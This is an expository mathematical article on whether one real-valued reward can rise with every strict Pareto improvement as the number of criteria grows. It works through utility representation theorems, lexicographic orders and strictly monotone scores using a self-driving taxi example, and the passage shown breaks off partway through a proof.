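# Can a single scalar reward respect strict Pareto improvement across unboundedly many criteria?

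## What do strict Pareto improvement and scalar reward mean?

A strict Pareto improvement is a change that makes something better in at least one respect and worse in none. The term is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists mostly apply it to people, so a policy that helps someone and harms no one is a Pareto improvement. The idea also applies to criteria such as safety or accuracy, as when an engineer compares two designs or a company scores a chatbot's answers. A scalar reward is a reward given as a single real number. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, normally uses scalar rewards.

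The question is whether we can give every option a single number that always goes up when the option strictly improves. With a handful of criteria, adding up the scores is enough. With infinitely many, the sum may be infinite or undefined. In that case, the answer depends on how many criteria there are and which options are possible.

### Options as lists of scores

Let K be the set of all criteria, which can have any size. An option x, which may be an outcome, an answer or a way of behaving, has a score x(k) on each criterion k in K, and higher is better. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro (2009), in *Existence, continuity and utility representation of strictly monotonic preferences*, use this set-up for consumption, with commodities as the criteria and amounts as the scores. They write x ≥ y when x(k) ≥ y(k) for every k, and x > y when x also scores higher than y on at least one criterion. So x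 > y means that x is a strict Pareto improvement on y.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Here are three ways of driving it, with invented scores out of ten.

| Option | Safety | Timeliness | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
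| A | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 6 |

B is a strict Pareto improvement on A because it is more punctual and otherwise the same. Neither B nor C is a Pareto improvement on the other, because C is safer and B is more punctual.

The comparison is hard to dispute because it needs no exchange rate between safety and punctuality. But it leaves many pairs of options unranked, and more of them as criteria are added. Suppose a fair coin decides, separately for each of n criteria, which of two options scores higher. The probability that one option beats the other on every criterion is then 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/4 for three criteria and 1/512 for ten.

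### Partial and complete orders

Pareto comparison is a partial order. Every option is at least as good as itself. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z (transitivity). If two options are each at least as good as the other, they have the same scores. A partial order may be incomplete, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options incomparable. B and C are one such pair, since neither is at least as good as the other. A complete ranking is transitive and compares every pair, though it may contain ties.

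Incomparability is different from a tie. If B and C were equal in value, any small gain for B would put it ahead. But if B's timeliness rises from 8 to 9, B is still incomparable with C, because C is still safer. Bowling and colleagues likewise distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference between them at all.

A complete ranking is strictly monotone if it always places a strict Pareto improvement higher. For the three taxis, this requires only that B goes above A. C can go on top, in between, at the bottom, or level with either of the others, so there are five strictly monotone rankings. Ranking options by their worst score can fail this condition. It never places a Pareto improvement lower, but it can place it level with the original option. For example, raising B's safety from 7 to 9 leaves its worst score at 6.

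### Two different jobs for a number

There are two things one might want a number to do, and discussions of scalar reward often run them together.

One is to represent a complete ranking that somebody has already chosen. This requires a function U, which economists call a utility function, such that x ranks at least as high as y exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y). We can then recover the ranking from the values of U.

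The other job is only to respect strict improvement, which requires a function f such that f(x) > f(y) whenever x is a strict Pareto improvement on y. Such a function can order incomparable pairs in any way. Economists call it a Richter–Peleg representation; a plainer name is "strictly monotone score". For the taxis, the plain sum of the scores gives A 18, B 21 and C 19. Counting safety three times gives A 32, B 35 and C 37. Both formulas score B above A, so both respect strict improvement, although the first ranks B highest and the second ranks C highest.

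Such a score loses information. If safety counts twice, B and C both score 28, but that total doesn't show whether they match on every criterion or each is better on a different one. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, make the general point that equal values don't show whether two options are indifferent or incomparable. A family of functions can show this if x counts as at least as good as y only when every function in the family ranks x at least as high as y. The criteria themselves form such a family, but they no longer give a single number.

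The function f still has the property that matters for optimisation: if x has the highest f among the available options, none of them is a strict improvement on x, because a strict improvement would have a higher f. Conversely, Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones*, report that a function whose maximisers are always undominated exists only where a strictly monotone one does. For Pareto comparison, this is because if the only options are y and a strict improvement x, a function that doesn't score x higher than y has y as a maximiser.

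A scalar can respect strict Pareto improvement without representing a particular ranking that also respects it. Lexicographic order is the standard example. It compares options by the first criterion on which they differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first differing letter. With safety first, C beats B and B beats A, and no gain in punctuality makes up for a loss of safety. If two criteria can each take any score from 0 to 1, no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order, yet the sum of the two scores rises with every strict improvement.

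Any strictly monotone f defines a complete, strictly monotone ranking, and f represents that ranking numerically. So a suitable scalar exists exactly when at least one strictly monotone ranking has a numerical representation. To prove that no such scalar exists, one must show that no strictly monotone ranking has a numerical representation.

### Reward, return and the reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. A policy is the agent's rule of conduct: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The return is the total reward that follows, usually with later rewards counting for less:

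G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10. The policy and the environment may both involve chance, so the agent aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

The reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. To make this precise, they define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. The hypothesis is then that for every such preference there are rewards and discounts (which may vary from step to step) such that the expected discounted sum of rewards ranks policies in the same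 way. They prove that this holds only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms, including completeness.

So the hypothesis is about whether a reward can represent a goal that is given as a ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions the requirement that the ranking be complete. It argues that a reward function can encode only goals that "reject both incomparability and incommensurability", and gives happiness and justice as examples of values that some people would refuse to rank against each other. This is a fair objection to the claim that a scalar can express every purpose. It has less force against a designer who accepts that a scalar will rank the incomparable cases in some way, and who requires only that every strict improvement raise the reward.

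Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the criteria separate by making the reward a vector with one entry for each objective. Each policy then has a vector of expected returns, so the policies are the options and the expected returns are their scores. As *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) notes, such a vector "only defines a partial order over policies", so designers usually turn it into one number using a rule called a scalarisation, such as a weighted sum.

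### Countable sets, uncountable sets and well-orders

A set is countable if all its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Finite sets are countable, as are the set of whole numbers and the set of fractions between 0 and 1. Listing the fractions with denominator 2, then those with denominator 3, and so on eventually reaches every fraction.

The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning that no list can contain all of them. Georg Cantor proved this by taking any supposed list and constructing a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. He avoided 0s and 9s so that the new decimal couldn't be another way of writing a number already on the list. Since every list misses at least one number, an uncountable set is larger than any set that can be listed.

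When K is infinite, lexicographic order may be unable to rank two options, because there may be no first criterion on which they differ. Suppose there is a criterion for each real number from 0 to 1, in the usual order, and two options differ on every criterion except number 0. There is no smallest number above 0, so there is no first difference. Putting the criteria in a well-order, an ordering in which every non-empty subset has a first member, avoids this problem. The integers are not well-ordered in their usual order, because they have no smallest member, but they are well-ordered when arranged as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on.

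Zermelo's theorem guarantees that every set has a well-order, but gives no method for finding one. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro use it to define a lexicographic ranking for any K. The ranking is complete and strictly monotone, because the first difference between an option and a strict improvement on it always favours the improvement. Strictly monotone rankings therefore exist however many criteria there are, though there may not be enough real numbers to represent them.

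### What "unboundedly many" can mean

On the most practical reading, the list of criteria is finite at every moment but can grow without a fixed limit. Rubrics in language-model training provide examples. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, usually another model, uses to score answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes OnlineRubrics, a method by Rezaei and colleagues in which a strong model compares pairs of answers at each training step and extracts new criteria from the differences. The method removes duplicates, adds the remaining criteria to a growing pool, and uses the pool for later rewards.

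A rubric can change without getting longer. In the worked example of *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a mathematics problem about a rectangle, the criteria change from a checklist centred on the outcome at step 50 to specific intermediate equations at step 350, but their number does not rise steadily. Rubrics there average about five criteria.

Changing the list of criteria can change what counts as an improvement. Suppose the taxi's designers add passenger comfort, on which A scores 6 and B scores 4. B is then no longer a strict improvement on A. Incomparable options stay incomparable however many criteria the designers add, but options that tied on every criterion may now differ. After each addition, the list is still finite and the designers can write a new formula. If they must fix one formula in advance for every criterion they might ever add, they are dealing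 with an infinite list.

In the countable reading of "unboundedly many", the criteria can be listed as 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. A taxi service with no closing date has such a list if each day's safety is a separate criterion.

An uncountable family has too many criteria for any list, even an infinite one. For example, a taxi's punctuality can be judged by the probability that it arrives within t minutes, with a separate criterion for every real number t between 0 and 60. The phrase "for every deadline within the hour" describes them all.

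### Which options are possible

Whether a scalar reward can respect strict Pareto improvement depends on which combinations of scores are possible, as well as on the size of K. At one extreme, every combination of scores between 0 and 1 is possible, so options can differ on any or all of the criteria. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro assume this when they prove that no real-valued representation exists for uncountably many criteria. Their proof also works if each criterion can vary only within a small range of its own, as long as every combination within those ranges is possible.

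At the other extreme, each option scores zero on all but a few criteria. An answer to a cooking question, for example, might score zero on every criterion for legal drafting. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro give a case with a criterion for every real number from 0 to 1, in which no score is negative and each option's scores have a finite sum, so only countably many of them can be above zero. That sum is a scalar that rises with every strict improvement, even though there are uncountably many criteria.

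The punctuality criteria lie between these extremes. A taxi can have a positive score on all of them, but the scores constrain one another, since the chance of arriving within 31 minutes is never lower than the chance of arriving within 30. If one taxi has a better chance than another of meeting some deadline, it also has a better chance of meeting all slightly later deadlines. A strict improvement therefore always raises the chance of meeting more than one deadline. Among taxis that always arrive within the hour, it also shortens the average journey, so the negative of the average journey time is a single real number that respects all of these uncountably many criteria.

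## When can a ranking be written as one real number per option?

To find out when a strictly monotone scalar exists, we need to know which complete rankings have a numerical representation. A ranking has one only if countably many options are enough to tell all the others apart. Giarlotta (2004), in *Representable Lexicographic Products*, describes the idea that every complete ranking has a representation as an "inveterate belief" of economists that Gérard Debreu disproved in 1954. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found the same claim in a finance textbook by Fama and Miller.

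### Countably many options

If the options can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, every complete ranking of them has a representation. Give each option x the score

U(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which xₙ ranks below x.

The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1, so the sum is always finite. Tied options have the same options below them, so they get the same score. If x ranks above y, then by transitivity everything below y is also below x. The option y is in some position m on the list, and it is below x but not below itself, so U(x) is at least U(y) + 2⁻ᵐ.

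This works for lexicographic order too. Suppose each taxi has a safety score and a timeliness score, both fractions from 0 to 1, and we rank the taxis lexicographically with safety first. There are countably many such pairs, so we can list them, starting with (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, ½), (½, 0), (½, ½), (½, 1), (1, ½) and continuing with pairs with larger denominators. The table gives the first nine terms of the sum for each of these taxis, from worst to best.

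| Taxi (safety, timeliness) | Position on the list | Positions of the taxis below it | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | none | 0 |
| (0, ½) | 5 | 1 | 0.500 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1, 5 | 0.531 |
| (½, 0) | 6 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.781 |
| (½, ½) | 7 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 0.797 |
| (½, 1) | 8 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 0.805 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.809 |
| (1, ½) | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.934 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | all the others | 0.936 |

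The later terms together add at most 1/512, or about 0.002, to any score. A single number per taxi represents this ranking, so a ranking can be lexicographic and still be written as one real number per option.

The sizes of the differences between scores are arbitrary, because a different list would give different numbers. But the formula leaves a gap above each option. For example, the taxi (0, 1) is second on the list, so every taxi that ranks above it scores at least 1/4 more. The gaps all fit between 0 and 1 because there are only countably many and they shrink quickly.

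### Order separability

A ranking of uncountably many options can also have a real-valued representation. If there is only one criterion, with scores from 0 to 1, the score itself represents the ranking. In general, a complete ranking has a real-valued representation if and only if it is order separable. Campión, Candeal and Induráin (2009), in *Semicontinuous Planar Total Preorders on Non-Separable Metric Spaces*, call a ranking order separable if there is a countable set D of options such that, whenever x ranks below y, some d in D ranks at least as high as x and no higher than y.

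The definition lets d tie with x or y, or be one of them. Otherwise it would exclude the whole numbers in their usual order, since no whole number lies strictly between 3 and 4.

To see that order separability is enough, list the members of D as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Let U(x) be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which dₙ ranks below x, plus the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which dₙ ranks below x or ties with it. Neither sum can fall as x rises in the ranking. If x ranks below y, take a member dₘ of D between them. If dₘ ties with x, it ranks below y, so it counts towards the first sum for y but not for x. If dₘ ranks above x, it counts towards the second sum for y but not for x. Either way, U(y) is at least U(x) + 2⁻ᵐ.

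For the converse, suppose that U represents the ranking. For every pair of fractions p < q, we put into D one option whose value lies between p and q, if there is one. There are only countably many pairs of fractions. If x ranks below y and some option z lies strictly between them, we can find fractions on either side of U(z) that are between U(x) and U(y), so D contains an option between x and y. The remaining pairs have nothing in between, and Giarlotta calls them jumps. At each jump from x to y, there is a fraction between U(x) and U(y). If we count tied options as one, different jumps have different fractions, so there are only countably many jumps, and we can add one option from each to D.

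### What continuity adds

Order separability can be hard to check because it depends on the ranking as a whole. Debreu's 1954 theorem replaces it with two simpler conditions, one on the ranking and one on the space of options.

A ranking is continuous if, for every option x, the limit of any convergent sequence of options at least as good as x is also at least as good as x, and the same holds for options no better than x. This definition needs a distance between options. A space with a distance is called a metric space, and it is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Pairs of real scores form a separable space because pairs of fractions are countable and come arbitrarily close to every pair.

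Debreu proved that every continuous ranking of a separable metric space can be represented by one real number per option. *On Non Representable Preferences* (Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso, 1993) credits a related theorem to Samuel Eilenberg (1941) and Debreu. That theorem covers separable spaces, even those without a distance, as long as they are connected, meaning that they cannot be split into two disjoint, nonempty closed pieces.

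The proof is short when the space is connected. Suppose x ranks below y. By continuity, the set of options above x and the set of options below y are both open, meaning that a small enough change to a member keeps it in the set. Together they cover the whole space, because any option that isn't below y is at least as good as y and therefore above x. In a connected space, two non-empty open sets that cover everything must overlap. The overlap is also open, so it contains a member of the countable set that comes close to every point. This member ranks strictly between x and y, so the countable set makes the ranking order separable.

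The same countable set works for every continuous ranking of the space. With finitely many criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, the options whose scores are all rational numbers form such a set. Varma (1989) notes in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* that an order-dense countable set also makes it possible to choose a continuous utility function. A utility function built from sums of 2⁻ⁿ is not generally continuous, because the sums leave gaps in its values.

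Lexicographic order is not continuous. If safety comes first, each of the taxis (0.51, 0), (0.501, 0), (0.5001, 0) and so on ranks above (0.5, 1), but their limit, (0.5, 0), ranks below it. The lexicographic ranking of pairs of fractions is also discontinuous, yet it has a representation, so continuity isn't necessary for one.

### Why lexicographic order fails on pairs of real numbers

Now let safety and timeliness take any real value from 0 to 1, again with safety first. Suppose a function U represents this ranking. For each safety score r, (r, 1) ranks above (r, 0), so U(r, 0) < U(r, 1). Let I(r) be the interval between these two numbers.

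If r < s, then (r, 1) ranks below (s, 0), because safety comes first. So U(r, 1) < U(s, 0), which means I(r) lies entirely below I(s) and the two intervals do not overlap.

Every interval of positive length contains a rational number, which is a ratio of two integers. All the rational numbers can be put in a list, so let q(r) be the first one on the list that lies in I(r). Different safety scores have different values of q(r) because their intervals do not overlap. We could then list all the real numbers r from 0 to 1 in the order in which their q(r) appear. But no list contains all the real numbers from 0 to 1, so no such function U exists.

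This proof uses only two timeliness scores, 0 and 1, so the representation fails even if the second criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the taxi has a child seat. Adding a small bonus for the seat, say 0.01, does not fix this. A taxi with safety 0.5 and a seat would score 0.51, higher than a taxi with safety 0.505 and no seat, although the ranking puts the safer taxi first. A smaller bonus fails in the same way for two taxis whose safety scores are closer together.

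The options don't need two scores. We can rank the real numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, putting the positive number first when two are equally far. Each distance above 0 then has a lower and a higher option, so the same proof applies.

Banerjee's *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (2018) extends Debreu's argument to rankings that compare options by one function and break ties with another. In one of his examples, the first function is the total x + y and the second is xy/(x + y), which favours the more balanced of two options with the same total. The options (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) both have a total of 1, but their tie-break values are 0.25 and 0.21. No real-valued function represents this ranking, because each positive total would need its own interval of real numbers. A designer who drops the tie-break can still use the total, which rises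 with every strict improvement.

### Which lexicographic orders have a representation

The order of the criteria matters. If the child seat comes first and safety second, we can give each taxi its safety score and add 2 if it has a seat. Every taxi with a seat then scores at least 2, and every taxi without one scores at most 1.

Giarlotta works out the general rule for lexicographic orders on well-ordered criteria, assuming that every combination of scores is possible and that each criterion has at least two possible scores. A representation exists in only two cases:

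- The criteria form a finite list or an infinite list 1, 2, 3, …, and each has only countably many possible scores.
- The list is finite, and every criterion except the last has only countably many possible scores. The last may have uncountably many, as long as its own ranking has a representation.

It may be surprising that one real number per list can rank infinite lists of yes-or-no answers by the first question on which they differ, since there are uncountably many such lists. If a yes to question n adds 2/3ⁿ to a list's score, all later questions together can add at most 1/3ⁿ, so they can never outweigh that first difference.

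But one real number per option is no longer enough if we add one more yes-or-no question, used only when two options agree on the whole infinite list. Each of the uncountably many sequences of answers would then need its own interval. If we put the extra question first instead, one real number per option is enough again, because the questions form an ordinary infinite list.

### The kinds of ranking that have no representation

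Beardon, Candeal, Herden and colleagues (2002), in *The non-existence of a utility function*, classify all the complete rankings that have no representation. They call a complete ranking without ties a chain; a ranking with ties becomes one if we treat each group of tied options as a single option. A chain has no representation if and only if it is of at least one of these types:

- A long chain contains a copy of the first uncountable ordinal, or of its reverse. This ordinal is a well-order with uncountably many members, each of which has only countably many before it. Each step up or down would need its own rational number, and there aren't enough.
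- A planar chain has the same order as some part of the lexicographic plane (the pairs of real numbers in lexicographic order) that has no representation, or contains such a part. The ranking by safety and then child seat is an example.
- An Aronszajn-like chain is built on an Aronszajn chain, which is uncountable and not long, and in which every part that has a representation is countable.
- A Souslin chain has no countable set of members that meets every non-empty open interval, even though any collection of non-overlapping open intervals in it is countable.

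The usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether Souslin chains exist, as *Linearly Ordered Families of Baire 1 Functions* (2011) notes. Giarlotta states the classification with three types (long, planar and Aronszajn) and does not list Souslin chains separately.

Planar and long chains matter most for scoring options. Tie-breaking rules produce planar chains. Long chains appear when there are uncountably many criteria and every combination of scores is possible.

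### Continuous rankings without a representation

Debreu's theorem requires a separable space, and for metric spaces this requirement can't be dropped. Arias de Reyna and colleagues prove that every non-separable metric space has a continuous ranking that can't be written as one real number per option.

Non-separable spaces arise easily when there are infinitely many criteria. Suppose the criteria are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with scores from 0 to 1, and the distance between two options is the largest difference on any criterion (or the least upper bound of the differences, if none is largest). Uncountably many options score only 0s and 1s, and any two of them are a distance of 1 apart, so no countable set can come close to all of them.

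Arias de Reyna and colleagues construct their ranking in a non-separable metric space. Such a space contains uncountably many points, each at least some fixed distance 3ε from the others, so balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. They label balls with the countable ordinals and rank each option by its height on the "long line", which has a copy of the interval between 0 and 1 inserted after each countable ordinal. The height is zero outside the labelled balls. Inside the ball labelled α, it rises continuously from zero at the edge to α at the centre.

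Ranking the balls by height on the long line is continuous, but no real-valued function represents it. If one did, some countable set of balls would include, for every ball, one at least as high. This set would be either a single highest ball or a sequence of balls whose values approach the function's supremum. But for any countable set of heights on the long line, there is a countable ordinal above them all, and some ball reaches it.

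This ranking doesn't depend on the criteria, so it doesn't rule out a strictly monotone score on the same space. But it shows that when the space is too large, continuity alone doesn't guarantee that a ranking can be written as one real number per option.

A continuous ranking can have a representation even on a non-separable space. Arias de Reyna and colleagues cite a theorem of Paulo Monteiro about path-connected spaces, in which a continuous path joins any two options. On such a space, a continuous ranking has a representation exactly when it is countably bounded, meaning that there is a countable set of options such that every option lies between two of them or ties with one. A ranking with a best and a worst option is always countably bounded. Campión and colleagues use the theorem to show that no continuous ranking of a path-connected metric space is planar.

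### Functions that preserve only strict comparisons

A strictly monotone score, or Richter–Peleg function, has to meet much weaker requirements than a score that represents a given complete ranking, and the concept applies to any partial order. It is named after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, who published work on such functions in 1966 and 1970.

For pairs of real scores, the lexicographic proof kept the intervals apart by using the fact that (r, 1) ranks below (s, 0) whenever r < s. In the Pareto order these two options are incomparable, so the intervals can overlap. For example, if an option's score is the sum of its pair, the interval for safety r runs from r to r + 1, and the intervals for safety 0.5 and 0.6 overlap from 0.6 to 1.5.

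*Extending Utility Representations of Partial Orders* notes that order separability, the existence of a countable dense set, is sufficient for a strictly monotone score on a partial order but not, in general, necessary. The Pareto order has no such set, because only options with safety exactly r lie between (r, 0) and (r, 1), and a countable set can't include one for every r. The sum of the two scores is still strictly monotone, as is any other function that increases strictly in each score.

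Such a function can even avoid ties. If both scores are at least 0 and less than 1, we can write them as decimals that don't end in an endless row of 9s and interleave their digits. A taxi with safety 0.75 and timeliness 0.32 gets 0.7352. If either score rises and neither falls, the first digit that changes goes up, so the combined number rises too. Both scores can be read back from this number, so two taxis tie only if both their scores match. But a larger number doesn't always mean a Pareto improvement. A taxi with safety 0.69 and timeliness 0.99 gets 0.6999, which is less than 0.7352, although neither taxi is a Pareto improvement on the other.

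A set of options is increasing if, whenever it contains an option, it also contains every option at least as good. A strictly monotone score exists if and only if there are countably many increasing sets such that, whenever x is strictly better than y, at least one of the sets contains x but not y.

If there are such sets, let f(x) be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which Aₙ contains x. If x is strictly better than y, then x belongs to every Aₙ that contains y and to at least one that does not, so f(x) is greater than f(y). Conversely, if f is a strictly monotone score, take for each rational number q the set of options with f above q. These sets are increasing and countable in number. If x is strictly better than y, some rational number lies between f(y) and f(x), and its set contains x but not y.

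For taxis with two real scores, the sets "safety above q" and "timeliness above q" pass the test when q ranges over the rationals from 0 to 1. The test fails for any partial order that contains a copy of the first uncountable ordinal in which each option is strictly better than all the earlier ones. A strictly monotone score would have to rise at uncountably many successive steps, and each rise would span a different rational number, but there are only countably many rationals.

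## How many criteria can one real number respect?

A single real number can respect strict improvement on any finite or countable list of criteria, whatever scores the options have. It can't do this for uncountably many criteria if every combination of scores is possible. If only some combinations are possible, the answer depends on which ones.

### Finitely many criteria

With n criteria, choose positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and give each option the score

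f(x) = w₁x(1) + w₂x(2) + … + wₙx(n).

If x is a strict improvement on y, none of these terms is smaller for x than for y and at least one is larger, so f(x) > f(y). Every weight has to be positive, because with a weight of zero on energy saving, a taxi that saved more energy and was otherwise the same would get no higher value of f.

With weights of 5 for safety, 2 for timeliness and 1 for energy saving, taxi A scores 51, B scores 57 and C scores 59. B beats A, as it must. C is 2 points safer than B but 4 points less punctual, so it comes first whenever safety has more than twice the weight of timeliness.

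A score can be strictly monotone without being a weighted sum. An option's worst score isn't strictly monotone, but adding 0.01 times its total makes it so. The taxis then score 5.18, 6.21 and 4.19, and raising B's safety from 7 to 9 lifts B from 6.21 to 6.23. *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) uses the general form of this method: if v never falls when an option improves and f is strictly monotone, then v + αf is strictly monotone for every positive α. Using every criterion as v and every positive fraction as α gives scores that together recover the whole Pareto order, although each alone loses information.

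No single score can pick out all the undominated options from every menu. Taxi B is a strict improvement on taxi A, and taxi C is incomparable with both. On the menu {B, C}, neither taxi dominates the other, so both would need the same score. The same is true of {A, C}, so A and B would tie even though B is better. Gorno and Monteiro give this argument for three abstract options. They also prove that if any strictly monotone score exists, then for each menu some strictly monotone score gives its highest value to exactly the undominated options. For the menu {A, B, C}, we can give B and C a score of 1 and A a score of 0.

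### A countable list with bounded scores

Suppose a taxi service has no closing date, and its safety on each day is a separate criterion scored from 0 to 1. If the service scores 0.5 every day, its total is infinite. Raising the score on the third day leaves the total infinite, so the plain sum does not reflect the improvement.

Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro avoid this with positive weights a₁, a₂, a₃, … that have a finite total. The score is

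f(x) = a₁x(1) + a₂x(2) + a₃x(3) + …

This sum is always finite because the scores are bounded, and it rises with every strict improvement for the same reason as before. With aₙ = 1/2ⁿ, the service that scores 0.5 every day gets a total of 0.5. If its score on day 3 rises to 0.9, the total rises by 0.4/8 to 0.55.

Many other weights work. Each row of the table uses weights that add up to 1 and shows how much a gain of 0.4 on a single day adds to the overall score.

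| Weight of day n | Gain on day 3 | Gain on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2ⁿ | 0.05 | 0.0000000004 |
| 1/(n(n + 1)) | 0.033 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ | 0.032 | 0.0019 |

The last row is ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9, scaled so the weights add up to 1. Weights of 1/n don't work, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero, so days far enough down the list count for very little.

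### A countable list with unbounded scores

If the daily score is the number of passengers carried, with no upper limit, no fixed positive weights a₁, a₂, … can keep the weighted sum finite for every option. An option could score at least 1/aₙ on each day n, which would make every term at least 1 and the sum infinite.

The remedy is to squash each score first, using an increasing function with bounded values. One such function is

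s(u) = u/(1 + |u|),

which always lies between −1 and 1. It turns 1 into 0.5, 3 into 0.75 and 9 into 0.9. Consider a service that carries 1, 3, 9, 27, … passengers, three times as many each day. With weights of 1/2ⁿ and no squashing, its sum is infinite. With squashing, the sum is 0.5/2 + 0.75/4 + 0.9/8 + …, or about 0.672. If the service carries 19 passengers on the third day instead of 9, the squashed score for that day rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the sum rises to about 0.679.

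Squashing changes how much a gain adds to the score, but it never turns a gain into a loss or a tie, which is all that strict monotonicity requires. For example, going from 1 passenger to 3 adds 0.25 to the squashed score, while going from 9 to 19 adds only 0.05.

*Representing preorders with injective monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2021) handles unbounded scores by turning them into yes-or-no tests. There is one test for each criterion and each rational number q, and an option passes if it scores at least q on that criterion. There are countably many tests, so we can number them 0, 1, 2, … and give test n the weight rⁿ, where r is between 0 and 1. An option's overall score is the total weight of the tests it passes. A strict Pareto improvement passes every test the original option passed and at least one more, so the overall score is strictly monotone.

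If r is less than 1/2, each test outweighs all later tests combined. With r = 1/3, for example, the later tests add up to half the weight of the current one. Two options then tie only if they pass exactly the same tests, and so have the same score on every criterion. Each infinite list of real scores can therefore have its own real number, just as each pair does when digits are interleaved.

### When countably many criteria detect every improvement

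These scores work because every strict improvement shows up on some criterion in the list. The list doesn't have to include all the criteria.

**Lemma.** Let K be a set of criteria of any size. Suppose K contains a countable list of criteria c₁, c₂, c₃, … such that, whenever one available option x is a strict improvement on another available option y, x scores higher than y on at least one criterion in the list. Then

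f(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ s(x(cₙ)) over all n

is strictly monotone for the whole of K.

**Proof.** The values of s lie between −1 and 1, so the sum is finite. If x is a strict improvement on y, then x scores at least as high as y on every criterion in K, including every cₙ, so no term is smaller for x. By assumption x scores higher on some cₙ, so that term is larger. Hence f(x) > f(y).

Alcantud and colleagues use essentially this sum for any partial order defined by a countable family of functions, after making the functions bounded. By the lemma, the family can leave out most of the criteria, because an improvement on an omitted criterion always comes with an improvement on a listed one and so still raises f.

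The punctuality criteria are an example. Suppose one taxi always takes 30.7 minutes and another always takes 30.3. The faster taxi does better on every deadline from 30.3 minutes up to, but not including, 30.7. These deadlines include 30.5, which is rational. Whenever one taxi has a better chance than another of meeting some deadline, it also has a better chance of meeting slightly later ones, so every improvement shows up at some rational deadline. Unlike the average journey time, the resulting score works for taxis that sometimes take more than an hour or never arrive.

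The same reasoning applies when scores vary continuously across the criteria. Suppose the criteria are the smoothness of a ride at each moment, and smoothness never jumps. If one ride is smoother than another at some moment, it is also smoother for a short time around that moment. That period includes a rational time, so comparing the rides at rational times is enough to detect any improvement.

The lemma also covers any countable set of options, however many criteria there are. For each pair of options in which the first is a strict improvement on the second, we can choose one criterion on which the first is better. There are only countably many pairs, so countably many criteria are enough to detect every improvement. Gorno and Monteiro reach the same conclusion for every partial order on a countable set, as do Alcantud and colleagues. The answers a language model can write form a countable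 set, because each is a finite text in a finite vocabulary and we can list the texts in order of length.

### Uncountably many criteria

Now suppose that K is uncountable and that one possible option scores 1 on every criterion. Any weighted sum with a positive weight on every criterion gives this option an infinite score. If only finitely many weights were above 1/m for each whole number m, we could list all the criteria, starting with those whose weights are above 1, then those above 1/2, and so on, and K would be countable. So for some m, infinitely many weights are above 1/m, and their sum is infinite.

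Replacing the weighted sum with another formula doesn't help. *Strictly monotonic preferences on continuum of goods commodity spaces* (Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro, 2010) proves the following theorem.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose K is uncountable and the options include every yes-or-no option, meaning every way of scoring 0 or 1 on each criterion. Then no strictly monotone ranking of the options has a real-valued representation.

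It follows that there is no strictly monotone score either, since any such score would represent a strictly monotone ranking.

To see how the proof works, take a taxi ride that lasts one hour, with a criterion for every moment t from 0 to 1. The taxi scores 1 on criterion t if it is within the speed limit at that moment and 0 if it is speeding. For each t, define two rides:

- xₜ is within the limit at every moment before t, and speeding from t onwards.
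- yₜ is within the limit at every moment up to and including t, and speeding afterwards.

The two rides differ only at moment t, where yₜ does better, so yₜ strictly improves on xₜ. Suppose U is a strictly monotone score. Then U(xₜ) < U(yₜ), so let I(t) be the open interval between these two numbers.

If s is a later moment than t, the ride xₛ is within the limit whenever yₜ is, and also between t and s. It is therefore a strict improvement on yₜ, so U(yₜ) < U(xₛ) and I(t) lies entirely below I(s). For example, with t = 0.3 and s = 0.7, the rides xₜ, yₜ, xₛ and yₛ are within the limit for the times [0, 0.3), [0, 0.3], [0, 0.7) and [0, 0.7], where a round bracket leaves out the endpoint. Each ride is a strict improvement on the one before.

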